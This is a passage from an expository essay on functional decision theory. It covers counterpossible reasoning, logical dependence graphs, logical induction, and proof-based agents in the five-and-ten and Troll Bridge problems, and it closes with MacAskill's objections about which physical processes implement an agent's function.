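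The change may also spread to other inputs. If 4 × 4 were 17, then 12 × 12, which is 9 × (4 × 4), would be 153, and f(12) would become "raise it". But 8 × 8 would be 4 × 17 = 68, so f(8) would still be "keep it down". She could also keep f(12) unchanged by denying that 12 × 12 is 9 × (4 × 4). Schwarz's worry about the outputs for other problems therefore arises even for a function this simple.

Ordinary logic doesn't help the agent choose. If she supposes that 4 × 4 = 17, she can still prove that 4 × 4 = 16, so 17 = 16. Subtracting 16 from both sides gives 1 = 0, and multiplying by 100 gives $100 = $0. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction (the principle of explosion), so she could equally prove that raising her hand would make her rich or that it would ruin her. Soares and Fallenstein ask "which laws of logic, precisely, are violated" when an algorithm outputs something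 it doesn't output, and they have no answer.

### Whether all counterpossibles are true

On Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis's standard theory of counterfactuals, "if A were true, C would be true" holds when C is true in the closest possible worlds where A is true. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, so the theory counts the conditional as true whatever C is. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, illustrate this with Thomas Hobbes, who thought he had squared the circle, which is impossible. On this theory, it is true that if he had succeeded, we would have been surprised, but it is also true that if he had succeeded, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured.

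FDT would fail if every conditional with an impossible antecedent were true. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem knows that her function outputs "one box". Every claim about what would happen if it output "two boxes" is then true, so each of the four possible payoffs ($0, $1,000, $1,000,000 and $1,001,000) gets a probability of 1. Her formula adds them up and values two-boxing at $2,002,000, although the boxes can hold at most $1,001,000.

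Timothy Williamson (not the Williamson who writes with Sandgren) nevertheless defends the orthodox view in *Counterpossibles*. He thinks some counterpossibles look false only because we judge them by a rule of thumb that usually works but can mislead us. Berto, French and colleagues reply in *Williamson on Counterpossibles* by defending the common-sense view that some are true and some are false. Yudkowsky and Soares could perhaps side with Williamson, since they think a hypothetical can be useful without being true.

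Opponents of the orthodox view usually add impossible worlds, where contradictions or other impossibilities hold, and judge a counterpossible by the closest of these. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds*, the need to make sense of counterpossible reasoning is a common argument for believing in such worlds. Daniel Nolan, one of the first to use them in this way, proposed that every possible world is closer to the actual world than any impossible world, which protects ordinary counterfactuals from strange results. But no possible world fits the FDT agent's supposition, and Nolan's condition doesn't rank impossible worlds against each other.

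Huang and Wen distinguish two kinds of impossibility. We can suppose that gold had atomic number 50, which they regard as metaphysically impossible, and still reason with classical logic. To suppose an outright contradiction, we need worlds where classical logic fails. A world in which f(4) is "raise it" can obey classical logic if some axiom of arithmetic fails there, but it contains a contradiction if all the axioms hold.

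In Huang and Wen's system, any combination of sentences can be true in the worlds where logic fails. If an agent supposes something contradictory, the basic system requires only that the supposition be true in the worlds she considers, and a stronger version adds that there must be at least one such world. Huang and Wen prove that their rules of inference are sound and complete. The system determines which inferences about counterpossibles are valid, but not which worlds the agent should consider, so it does not determine what would happen to the $100.

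FDT needs a measure of closeness that gives the right answer about the agent's twin. As Rasmussen points out, Lewis already treated closeness as a vague matter of similarity, with context helping to decide which similarities counted. With impossible worlds, similarity may even favour the wrong hypothetical. Suppose that the agent and her twin will both cooperate. A world in which their shared function outputs "defect" only in her room differs from the actual world in one person's act, while a world in which it outputs "defect" in both rooms differs in two. Both worlds are impossible, and if she treats the one with fewer changes to what people do as closer, she gets CDT's hypothetical. FDT requires her to give more weight to keeping the function's output the same everywhere, but the logic of impossible worlds gives her no reason to do so.

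### A graph of logical dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid choosing among impossible worlds. They first describe an operator called "true", which would take any logical sentence and adjust the agent's beliefs to represent a scenario in which that sentence held. The agent could use it to estimate how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to define such an operator, so they assume that the agent already has a graph of what depends on what, in mathematics as well as in the physical world, and they apply Pearl's intervention to that graph.

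This keeps contradictions out of her calculation. In the toy case, the graph has an arrow from the evenness of 4 × 4 to f(4). When she sets f(4) to "raise it", she deletes that arrow, so her model can contain both an even square and a raised hand. She never proves that $100 is nothing, because she recalculates only the variables downstream of f(4) and draws no other conclusions. But whoever drew the graph had to decide whether the second predictor's forecast is downstream. Raising her hand is worth $100 if it is and nothing if it isn't. The graph contains an answer to the question about arithmetic but no account of how to reach it.

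Soares and Fallenstein give a case in which the missing arrow would change the agent's choice. Her opponent in a prisoner's dilemma does the same as she does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets nothing. If the graph has an arrow from her algorithm to the opponent's act, then

- cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6
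- defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

Without the arrow, defecting is better by 1, however likely the opponent is to cooperate. Soares and Fallenstein think that a method for drawing this graph would have to find algorithms that only resemble the agent's, or that contain a rough model of her, as well as exact copies of her algorithm.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that CDT, like FDT, takes its graph as an input. But they concede that FDT's formula "rests on shakier philosophical foundations", because Pearl's methods for learning a causal graph have no logical counterpart yet. They are also unsure whether a satisfactory graph of logical dependence is possible within Pearl's framework.

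### Whether the gap is only technical

Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty technical because mathematicians already reason about claims that may be impossible. The twin prime conjecture, for example, says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. Mathematicians can say that if it were false, there would be a largest such pair. But they deduce this in the ordinary way, without changing the rest of mathematics. They can do that because, for all they know, the conjecture is false. If someone proved it, continuing the same deductions would lead to a contradiction.

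Mathematicians also suppose things they know to be false, in proofs by contradiction. Someone who wants to show that the square root of 2 isn't a fraction supposes that it is and derives a contradiction. That is all she needs, so she drops the supposition. An agent who follows FDT can't stop at a contradiction, because she wants to know how much money she would have if the supposition were true.

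Mathematicians could replace Euclid's parallel postulate with its denial and get consistent geometries because the postulate doesn't follow from Euclid's other axioms. But 4 × 4 = 16 follows from a few elementary rules for adding and multiplying. Someone who denies it and wants to stay consistent has to give up one of those rules, and she still has to decide which.

The agent resembles a mathematician with an open conjecture only while she doesn't know her own output. In Newcomb's problem, she can soon be almost certain that she will take one box. She still has to evaluate two-boxing, and its merits shouldn't change as she becomes surer that she will reject it.

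Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that people handle such problems fairly well, since they can tell when others are predicting them and act accordingly. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) argues similarly that it may be impossible that f(x) = c, but if our decision function is optimal, it must deal with such hypotheticals somehow. This suggests that a good method exists, if our decision function is anywhere near optimal, but it doesn't show that the method involves supposing that a fixed function gives an output it doesn't give. Someone who thinks "if I lied, she would see it in my face" is supposing something possible and can draw on past lies.

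A gap is technical if people agree on what would fill it but can't yet produce it. For example, nobody has proved the twin prime conjecture, but mathematicians know what would count as a proof. There is no such agreement on what would make one graph of logical dependence correct and another incorrect. Soares was less confident three years before the FDT paper, when he and Fallenstein wrote that it wasn't clear whether questions about the effects of violating logic were even meaningful. That doubt is philosophical, and the fact that people reason well in practice doesn't remove it.

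### Probabilities for unfinished calculations

An agent might avoid impossible suppositions by evaluating each output before she knows which one her function gives. Yudkowsky and Soares mention an evidential version of FDT that would do this by conditioning on the sentence "my function outputs a". The agent would need probabilities that represent logical uncertainty, which standard probability theory doesn't allow.

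In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) illustrate the problem using the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it is a mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. Under the laws of probability, a claim can't be less probable than something that implies it. A perfect Bayesian would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation.

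Their solution treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50%. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices, one set for each day, against which no trader can make unlimited profits by using an efficiently computable strategy and risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that meets this condition. It learns to give a probability of about 10% to a distant digit of π being a 7, and it also learns when a program's outputs always fall in a certain range.

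A logical inductor can therefore have reasonable probabilities for f(x) before anyone has calculated it. However, its probability for any disproved claim falls to zero in the limit. Conditioning on the claim is then undefined, as it was for EDT with acts of probability zero. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) lists as an open question whether logical inductors have good beliefs about counterpossibilities.

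Conditioning on an output can mislead an agent even if the output's probability is well above zero. Soares and Fallenstein warn that it may bring back EDT's difficulties. Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure that f(4) is "keep it down". If she conditions on it being "raise it", she might conclude that she has misremembered how f works. She would then be considering a case in which her memory is wrong, instead of the merits of raising her hand.

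Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, accepts that a Bayesian can't evaluate an option she is certain not to take, and requires her to remain uncertain whether she will take each option. He separates the part of an agent that forms beliefs from the part that decides. He argues that the first can't fully predict the second because the deciding part might change slightly in the last few seconds.

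This doubt is realistic, but it is the wrong kind for Newcomb's problem. If the agent is otherwise sure that she will take one box, she will take both only if something changes at the last moment, after the predictor has studied her. So if she takes both, the closed box is probably full, and two-boxing looks about $1,000 better. She has evaluated what happens in a glitch, much as Demski and Garrabrant's job applicant learned only about thefts that nobody could foresee.

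Hoang also proves that an agent with such doubts can't always expect to choose well. Suppose a predictor knows how likely the agent thinks she is to choose each of ten closed boxes, and puts a prize in the first box that she thinks she has at most a 10% chance of choosing. If the agent knows all this, she knows where the prize is, yet she must think it at least 90% likely that she will choose an empty box. Hoang concludes that no decision procedure can guarantee that an agent makes the choice she estimates to be best.

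### Defining an intervention on a logical fact

A logical do-operator would let the agent set a mathematical fact, and would include a rule for determining what depends on it. The rule might come from probabilities. Statisticians can infer much of a causal graph by checking which variables become independent once they know the values of others, and an agent could try the same with logical facts that she hasn't yet worked out.

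Before anyone has added 6288 and 1048, the two calculators' displays are correlated, but once the agent knows the sum, neither display gives her any more information about the other. She would expect this if arrows went from the sum to both displays, but also if they formed a chain from the first display to the sum to the second display. Intervening on the first display would change the second in the chain but not in the other graph. The sum and the two displays aren't enough to rule out the chain, though more facts might be.

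The method also fails once she knows the sum and both displays, because there are then no correlations left to examine. To use it, she would have to go back to a state of belief in which she didn't know these facts. A logical inductor has a series of earlier states, but it isn't clear which one she should use.

She could instead call two facts related if a proof of one makes the other easier to prove. This works even for facts she already knows. But a proof of either fact helps about equally in proving the other, so this relation doesn't show which fact depends on which. The direction of dependence determined how an agent who follows FDT should bet on the past.

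Any such operator also has to deal with what the agent has already seen. The effects of a physical act lie in the future, but the logical consequences of her output may include a prediction that someone made yesterday, and she may have read it. If she holds that observation fixed while supposing a different output, the prediction can't change with the output, so she has to set aside something she knows to let it change.

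### Doing without the impossible supposition

A more radical approach is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. She could then use material conditionals. A material conditional "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. Before choosing, she looks for conditionals she can prove, such as "if I raise my hand, I get $100", and takes the option with the best guaranteed result. She doesn't need to consider impossible worlds, because a material conditional is a claim only about the actual world.

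If she keeps her hand down, then "if she raises it, she gets $100" and "if she raises it, she loses everything" are both true. Her comparison therefore makes sense only while she doesn't know what she will choose. Once she has calculated what she will do, she can't use it to judge whether she chose well.

Soares and Fallenstein show how this reasoning can fail, using a program that always outputs "Low". The outputs "High", "Med" and "Low" would yield payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. A procedure that looks for the program's best output can prove that the program never outputs "Med". It can therefore prove that if the program outputs "Med", the payoff is 3, and it may recommend "Med" over "High". An agent who proves something about her own choice too early can be misled in a similar way.

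Alternatively, the agent can let her program vary. Suppose she discovers that she is a robot running program A, and that A keeps her hand down. She can say that if she had raised it, she would have been running a different program, B. This involves no contradiction, so she can go on using ordinary logic. But her programmers would have had to write B, and something earlier would have had to lead them to write it. She keeps claim 4 and gives up claim 3, as she would if she supposed that she was a different kind of person.

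She also has to decide what the rest of a world containing B would be like. Suppose she has chosen many times between a left-hand path, which has always paid $10, and a right-hand path, which pays $5. A program that went right after that experience might be more likely to exist in a world where going right sometimes pays very well. If she thinks that in such a world it has a one in ten chance of paying $100 and otherwise pays $5, she values going right at 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $5 = $14.50. That is more than the $10 she expects from going left, so she goes right and gets $5.

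A defender can reply that FDT's hypothetical is stranger still, since it requires a program that correctly picks the best-paying path to pick the worse one. This is reasonable, but she still loses $5. She might do better to imagine the smallest change, a program exactly like A except that it goes right on this one occasion. Very little else would have to be different, and she would expect the usual $5. But if she is playing against a twin, she has to decide whether the twin's program contains the same exception. If it doesn't, she defects. If it does, she has to justify changing two programs when she set out to change as little as possible.

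## Agents that can prove what they will do

Reasoning with material conditionals becomes exact when the agent and its world are both computer programs. If the agent can read both programs, it has enough information to calculate everything that will happen, including its own choice.

### "Could" as what the agent can prove

In *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, Vladimir Slepnev (2010) describes a world program that runs an agent program and returns the agent's utility. The world program takes no input, so its output is constant. *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) accepts the odd-sounding consequence that the agent is trying to control a number that is already fixed.

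For Newcomb's problem, the world program does the following:

- It puts $1,000 in the first box.
- It runs the agent program. If the output is 2 ("take both boxes"), it leaves the second box empty, and otherwise it puts $1,000,000 there.
- It runs the agent program again and pays out the second box, adding the first box if the output is 2.

The agent program has three steps:

1. Search for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if the agent outputs a, the world outputs u".
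2. Pick the statement with the highest u.
3. Output the a in that statement.

The agent soon proves from the world program alone that output 1 implies $1,000,000 and output 2 implies $1,000, so it takes one box.

The second statement has a false "if" part, since the agent never outputs 2. This does no harm as long as the agent can't prove that the "if" part is false. If it could, it could also prove that output 2 implies a billion dollars, because a false statement implies anything. It would then output 2, contradicting its own proof. So if its axioms are sound, it never proves that the rejected option is impossible, however long it has to think.

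Slepnev thinks this gives "could" a workable meaning in a deterministic world. The agent could take both boxes in the sense that it can prove what would follow if it did and can't rule out doing so. This account gives up the second of the four claims about the raised hand, because the agent never needs a coherent situation in which it takes the other option.

The argument guarantees that the agent is right about the option it takes, but not about the others. A reader's reply to Slepnev's post gives an example of how this can go wrong. Suppose output 1 yields 1,000 and output 2 yields 5, but an agent believes that if it outputs 1 it will get 1, and if it outputs 2 it will get 5. It outputs 2 and gets 5. Both beliefs are now true, the first because the agent didn't output 1, and nothing that happens will refute them. An agent can therefore choose badly even when the conditionals it relies on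 are true. Slepnev's agent does better because it uses only conditionals it can prove before it chooses, but even proof is not enough for a slightly different agent.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. In the version Demski and Garrabrant give, A() is the output of the agent program and U() is the output of the world program. The world program pays whatever the agent takes:

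- If A() = 10, return 10.
- If A() = 5, return 5.

The agent program looks for a reason to take the $5:

- Spend a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
- If the search finds a proof with x greater than y, return 5.
- Otherwise, return 10.

If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5. One would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the $10, since the $5 isn't better.

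The explanation is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □X mean that X is provable in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Then

□(□P → P) → □P

In words, if the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. This is surprising because anyone who trusts the system believes that whatever it proves is true, but the system can prove that a given statement is true if provable only when it can already prove the statement itself. For example, a consistent system can't prove 0 = 1, so it also can't prove that it will never prove 0 = 1, which means it can't prove its own consistency.

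Now let P be "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. The agent, if it searches for long enough, finds a proof of P.
3. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent returns 5.
4. The world program then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
5. The agent doesn't return 10, so the second half of P is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
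6. So if P is provable, P is true.

PA can carry out this reasoning about the two programs, so it proves □P → P and therefore, by Löb's theorem, P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the $10 because it can prove that taking it yields nothing, and this is true only because the agent rejects the $10. Every step of the argument is valid, even though it sounds circular.

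More thought doesn't correct the mistake. The agent can easily prove the sensible claim that if A() = 10 then U() = 10, but this doesn't contradict the claim that if A() = 10 then U() = 0. Together they imply that A() isn't 10, which is true. Experience doesn't help either, because an agent that never takes the $10 never sees the result of taking it. An EDT agent who is certain she will take the smaller sum is stuck in much the same way, but she had to start with that strange belief, while this agent starts with only two correct programs and the axioms of arithmetic.

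People also make odd predictions about options they have already rejected. Someone who knows she will take the $10 might think that she would have to be blind to take the $5. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this does her no harm, because she still gets the $10. The formal agent, however, makes its absurd prediction about the better option, the $10.

Changing the agent's rule of taking the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 otherwise may not solve the problem. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that looks for any proof about what both bills would yield and takes the better bill. If it checks short proofs first, it takes the $10, since the sensible proof is very short. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they hardly get longer when the world program becomes harder to analyse. So if the world program is more complicated but pays the same amounts, the agent may find a spurious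 proof first.

### Doing the opposite of what it proves

Slepnev's original agent avoids this trap if its search is long enough to find the sensible proof, because it acts on the highest value it has found and ignores the proof that the $10 yields nothing. But the maximum length of proof is arbitrary, as he acknowledges in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). There he removes the limit and adds a rule that Vladimir Nesov proposed, known as "playing chicken with the universe". The new agent works like this:

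1. If PA proves that the agent won't take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a utility u such that PA proves "if A() = a then U() = u". Give up if there isn't one.
3. Take the action with the highest u.

Suppose PA proved that taking the $10 yields nothing. PA also proves that taking the $10 yields $10, so it would prove that the agent won't take the $10. The agent's first step would then make it take the $10, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA proves only truths, there is no spurious proof to find, and the agent takes the $10 without ever acting on the first step.

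Someone who trusts PA can work out that this agent takes the $10, but PA itself can't prove it. As Slepnev puts it, "determinism is just out of the formal system's reach". If PA could prove that the agent takes the $10, it would also prove that the agent won't take the $5, and that second proof would make the agent take the $5.

To carry out the first two steps, the agent has to know whether a proof exists, however long. Slepnev therefore gives it a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will ever stop, which no computer could do. Soares and Fallenstein think the oracle is forgivable in a definition of the best choice, rather than a practical method for finding it. They are more troubled by cases where predictive power hurts the agent. In a game from Slepnev, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. Each gets that many dollars if the numbers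 add up to 10 or less, and otherwise both get nothing. A human who has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor writes 9. The agent proves that she will, so it writes 1 and gets $1.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, examines how much an agent must know about itself for the five-and-ten argument to work. The agent must be able to prove that it will find the spurious claim about the $10 before the sensible one. He considers agents that go through a list of possible payoffs for each action and accept the first one they can prove. If the agent first checks whether the $5 yields 5 and whether the $10 yields 0, it takes the $5. If it first checks whether each bill yields 10, the highest possible payoff, it takes the $10.

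Benson-Tilsen proves that for this class of agents, starting every list with the best possible payoff is the only order that guarantees the best choice whatever the real payoffs are. This has the same effect as Nesov's rule. If the agent could prove that it won't take some action, it could also prove that the action has the best possible payoff, which would make the action attractive. But Benson-Tilsen isn't satisfied with the rule, because the agent seems to be "deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge". It's also unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could rewrite its own program.

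The rule also makes the agent reason strangely about the options it rejects. Once PA has proved what each bill pays, the agent can take the $5 only through the first step, after PA has proved that it won't. PA can also prove that this is the only way the agent could take the $5, so the hypothetical in which the agent takes it is one in which PA has proved something false. This makes no difference with the two bills, because the $5 bill pays $5 whatever the agent's reason for taking it, but it matters a great deal if the payoff depends on whether the agent's reasoning is sound.

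### Acting at random

Real agents are uncertain about their own hardware, but Demski and Garrabrant think that a little uncertainty often doesn't help them avoid the problem. If an agent is 95% sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem, the spurious proof can still go through within that 95%. Uncertainty also gives the agent some expectation about each option, but it doesn't make that expectation reasonable, as the cosmic ray case showed.

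A better repair is what Demski and Garrabrant call epsilon-exploration, the kind of random experiment their job applicant tried. The agent takes each action with some small probability, ε. If it could tell when it was about to explore, it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. One way to prevent this is to have it take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do.

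Exploration is closely related to Nesov's rule, as Abram Demski shows in *Troll Bridge* by setting out a series of rules:

- Take an action if you can prove that you won't.
- Take it if you give it probability zero.
- Take it if you give it a probability below ε.
- Take it at random with probability ε.

The first two are nearly the same for an agent whose probabilities respect proofs, and they ensure that it can always reason about each option without contradiction. The last two also ensure that it has some experience of each option.

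An agent with copies faces a difficulty like that of the job applicant, who learned only about unpredictable thefts. In the discussion of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, one reader suggests that the agent imagine a tiny chance of acting at random. Slepnev answers that this works only if all the copies make the same random choices, which isn't realistic in games like the prisoner's dilemma. If the copies randomize independently, the agent mostly sees what happens when it defects and its twin doesn't.

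### Troll Bridge

Demski credits his main results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as faulty logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, an explosion is worth −10, and going another way is worth 0. In the logical version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic (PA) is inconsistent. The agent takes the action with the highest utility it can prove, using a method that avoids the usual spurious proofs.

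The following argument can be carried out in PA:

1. Suppose it is provable that crossing yields −10, and suppose the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent crosses only if it has also proved that crossing yields something better.
3. PA has then proved two different results for an action that the agent takes, so PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing yields −10.

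So if it is provable that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that crossing yields −10, so the agent does not cross the bridge.

Staying off the bridge may be reasonable for an agent that acts only on proofs. It can't prove that PA is consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe. But we would expect it to be unsure what would happen if it crossed. Instead, it is certain that the bridge would explode, reasoning as if its crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

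The probabilistic version leads to a worse choice. The agent now weighs risks in the usual way, except that it takes any action to which it gives probability zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this exception. Let δ be the probability that it would. Crossing should then be worth

10(1 − δ) − 10δ = 10 − 20δ

so the agent should cross if δ is less than a half. But suppose it is provable that crossing yields −10. The agent is certain of whatever is provable, so it can't cross because crossing looks better. It could cross only because of the exception, and then the troll would blow up the bridge. Löb's theorem again turns this into a proof that crossing yields −10. The agent never gets to weigh the small risk, and it would still refuse to cross if the explosion cost it only a millionth of a unit.

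Learning from experience may not solve the problem either. Demski considers an agent that explores at random, faces the bridge many times and uses logical induction to form its beliefs. The troll now blows up the bridge on exploratory crossings as well. Demski says, without giving the proof, that the agent may cross safely for a long time and then stop for good once it finds the argument against crossing. An agent that learned only by trial and error, without logical reasoning, could keep crossing if it started out optimistic enough.

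One reader replied to Demski that the argument sounds reasonable when stated informally. An agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that its own logic is consistent, which only an inconsistent system could prove. Demski answered that a chess player considering a move has to work out its consequences without assuming she would be mad to make it. Otherwise she may avoid a move only because it looks mad, when it looks mad only because she avoids it.

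He calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion". The agent treats its own crossing as a sign that something is wrong with the agent. Like an EDT agent, it adds the act to what it knows and looks at what follows, as if it had merely observed the act. So replacing conditional probabilities with proofs doesn't get rid of EDT's problem.

A defender could reply that the case is unfair, since the troll punishes the agent for its reasons as well as its actions. Demski allows that the problem may be too hard. But he originally presented it as a test of which hypotheticals are correct, and an agent can fail that test even if nobody meets such a troll. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* contains a version with no troll, in which one action pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the other pays 5. Demski describes the result as a catch-22,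 since agents need something like Nesov's rule to avoid spurious proofs, but the rule makes them vulnerable to the argument about the bridge.

### Whether a chooser must be ignorant of its choice

Nesov's rule makes the agent's choice unprovable and random exploration makes it unpredictable, so in both cases the agent cannot know what it will choose until it has chosen.

It is reasonable to see this as a resolution. An agent that already knew its choice would have nothing left to decide, which is close to Levi's and Spohn's view that deliberation leaves no room for predicting oneself. Slepnev's agent doesn't know its choice in advance, but this ignorance doesn't depend on a gap in the laws of nature or on a false belief. The agent has the complete programs for itself and its world, and every conditional it acts on is true. An observer with stronger axioms can know what the agent will do,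 and the agent can know what it chose once it has acted. The agent also has a definite value for the option it rejects and a proof to support that value, which a simple appeal to ignorance didn't provide.

But choosers don't seem to need this ignorance. Someone who sees a $5 bill and a $10 bill on a table knows that she will take the $10, and she also knows that taking the other bill would have given her $5. The formal agent must not know its choice in advance, because that knowledge would ruin its estimate of the other option. A theory with correct hypotheticals wouldn't have this weakness. Benson-Tilsen offers his result only as modest evidence that agents who can see all the consequences of their beliefs must limit their self-knowledge, and he hopes that a theory of logical uncertainty will let them avoid this limit.

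Keeping an agent ignorant of its own choice doesn't solve the problem either. On the bridge, an agent that follows the rule can't prove that it won't cross, because if it could, it would cross. Yet it still misjudges what would happen if it crossed. The difficulty that the rule was meant to remove comes back when the agent considers the option it rejects, so the rule is better described as moving the problem than resolving it.

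One way of evaluating options works even for an agent with full self-knowledge. Benson-Tilsen notes that if the payoff depends only on what the agent does, the agent could consider what payoff any program with a given output would receive. If a program always takes the $10, it gets $10, and if it always takes the $5, it gets $5. The agent can know both facts along with its own choice, and neither is true merely because its "if" part is false.

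Slepnev doesn't use the method of trying out other programs in place of the agent's, because he wants to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction. The method requires someone to first mark every place in the world where the agent's program runs. In Newcomb's problem, if they replace the program that picks the boxes but miss the predictor's copy, taking both boxes looks better by $1,000. Slepnev's agent can recognise a copy written in different code if it can prove that the two programs give the same output. In his examples, though, the world is already a program. In a physical world, someone must first say which processes are running the agent's program.

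## Which physical processes carry out the agent's function

FDT also needs an account of which physical processes carry out the agent's function, because its advice to an agent facing a predictor's machine depends on whether the machine computes that function or merely behaves much as she does. There may be no fact about which it does.

### Calculators with different labels

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that there is no fact of the matter about which algorithm a physical process runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that is like ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. For 6288 + 1048 it displays −7336. If the sign means the same there as it does here, the calculator adds two numbers and outputs the negative of the sum, so it runs a different algorithm from ours. If people there write positive numbers with the sign and negative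 numbers without it, the calculator runs the same algorithm in another notation. MacAskill thinks that nothing in the devices settles which description is right. If he is correct, nothing settles whether a predictor's simulation ran the agent's algorithm either.

Hilary Putnam and John Searle had used a similar argument against the idea that the mind is a computer program. Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine that moves through a limited number of states. Suppose the automaton goes through states A, B, A, B while a rock goes through four slightly different physical states. If we define "A" as the rock's first or third state and "B" as its second or fourth, the rock runs the automaton. Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor.

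MacAskill says that almost all accounts of computation allow too many implementations, because most require only some mapping from physical states to computational ones. Under one of these mappings, part of the US economy might match the agent's algorithm. When the agent imagined a different output, she would then have to imagine a different economy too, and the economic difference could matter more to her than what is in the boxes.

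The calculator example is less of a threat to FDT than the economy example. In the discussion of MacAskill's post, one reader replies that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that relabelling the outputs of one gives the outputs of the other. An agent can likewise imagine herself outputting "one box" while her simulation outputs "une boîte". Whether or not we call the two algorithms the same, the foreign calculator's display depends on what 6288 + 1048 is, which is all that subjunctive dependence requires. The predictor's procedure also fixes what the simulation's output means in practice, since one output leads the predictor to fill the box and the other doesn't.

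David Chalmers and others have answered the argument about rocks by requiring that a mapping also be right about what the system would have done from other starting states or with other inputs. The rock's mapping covers only the single run it was made up to fit, whereas a calculator gives the right answer for any sum we enter. This test is also easy to understand, because we could have pressed different keys. But it doesn't pick out exactly one function, since two functions that differ only for numbers too long to enter fit the calculator equally well. An agent who supposes a different output has to know which function she is supposing has that output.

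Demski calls the objection "obviously a big challenge for FDT" and agrees that a successful account must not make the economy vary with the agent's choice. He also thinks he needs facts about computation for other reasons, since in his view whether an organism is suffering depends on what computations it carries out. People who share this view can't dismiss FDT merely for relying on such facts, but the view doesn't give anyone else a reason to believe in them.

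### Predictors that use a crude sign

A predictor may be accurate without modelling the agent. In one of MacAskill's examples, Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and the predictor knows only the agent's nationality. In another, the predictor has painted the transparent box the agent's favourite colour, knowing that the agent will find it hard to leave that box behind. Neither predictor runs anything like the agent's algorithm, so FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks most predictors would work in ways like these, and he objects that the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor works.

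Defenders of FDT can accept this advice, as *Cheating Death in Damascus* does for the predictor who looks only at eye colour, because taking one box doesn't make an English agent Scottish. But if the predictor's method matters this much, FDT needs a criterion for which methods count as carrying out the agent's function.

MacAskill argues that any such line leads to sudden changes of advice. Suppose a physical condition, S, makes people more likely to take one box and also causes money to appear in the closed box. If nobody is making predictions, FDT recommends taking both boxes. But if someone examines each person for S and puts the money in when she sees that S will lead that person to take one box, she looks like a predictor, so FDT presumably recommends taking one box. S still explains both the choice and the money. In many intermediate cases she understands only part of what S implies,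 and somewhere among them a tiny change in her would reverse the advice.

Several readers answered that every theory that picks the best option can change its recommendation over a small difference. For example, a traveller switches hotels when one becomes a penny cheaper. But she loses almost nothing if she gets a close comparison wrong. By contrast, if dependence is all or nothing and the predictor is 99% accurate, taking one box is $1,000 worse than taking both when the prediction doesn't depend on the agent's choice, and $979,000 better when it does.

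The gap closes if dependence comes in degrees. Let d be the degree to which the prediction depends on the agent's output, from 0 to 1, and suppose that imagining one-boxing instead of two-boxing raises the probability of a full box by 0.98d. The advantage of taking one box is then

$980,000 × d − $1,000

This rises smoothly and passes zero when d is about 0.001. The advice changes there, but the options are almost equally good, as with the hotels. The agent does need a fairly exact estimate of d, because even very slight dependence justifies taking one box.

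Demski suggests how partial dependence might arise. Suppose the agent is Scottish and was going to take both boxes, partly because of a fairy tale that she and 10% of Scots read as children. If she imagines taking one box, she might imagine those other readers doing the same. This may not change a forecast based on what most Scots do. But if the predictor fills each Scot's box with a probability equal to the proportion of Scots who take one box, the other readers' switch is worth $100,000 to her.

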